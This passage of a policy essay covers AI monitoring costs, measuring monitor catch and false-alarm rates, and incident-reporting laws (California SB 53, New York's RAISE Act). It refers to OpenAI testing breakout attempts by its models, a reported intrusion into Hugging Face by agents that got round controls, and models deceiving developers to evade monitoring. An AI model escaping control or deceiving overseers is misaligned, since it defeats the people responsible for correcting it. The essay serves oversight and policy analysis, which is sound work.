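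Monitoring takes a lot of computing even when nothing goes wrong. OpenAI puts it at roughly 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. OpenAI also says the new security standards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company accepted these burdens, which counts in favour of the rule, but they also give it a standing reason to relax the rule.

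OpenAI could measure how well its monitors work without waiting for another incident. It already tests the research environment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out, which shows how often the monitors catch a real attempt. It would have to measure the false-alarm rate during ordinary work. If it published both rates and the number of pauses, outsiders could see whether staff were following the 30-minute rule.

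### Laws that require a report

Incident-reporting laws also use events as triggers, but they require a company to tell the government, not to stop. California's Senate Bill 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
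- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

California requires a developer to report such an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. New York amended its law to follow California's closely, so the main difference is the deadline.

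The first three items are mostly observable once the harm has happened, because people can establish that someone has died. The fourth depends on judgement, and it is the only one that could plausibly cover the Hugging Face intrusion, since OpenAI reported no deaths or injuries. Someone would have to decide whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or merely got round its controls, whether a test of hacking skill counts as one designed to bring out deception, and whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A listed event can therefore be as open to argument as risk levels such as "High" or "Critical".

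The reporting deadlines wouldn't have made much difference in July. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion publicly on July 21. If it discovered the incident on July 20, it would have had until July 23 under New York's rule and August 4 under California's. A deadline matters more when a company would rather keep an incident quiet. Even then, the reporting period starts only once the company knows about the incident, so a developer that monitors poorly could go longer without having to report.

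Definitions can also differ between the law and a company's own rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, says that the company's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. An event might require safeguards under one document without requiring a report under the other. Staff on call need a single list of events to escalate under either document.

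Neither law would clearly have required a report about the alert on June 27, which involved no injury and no obvious deception. An AI record as useful as airlines' flight data would need to include alerts that staff investigated and decided not to act on.
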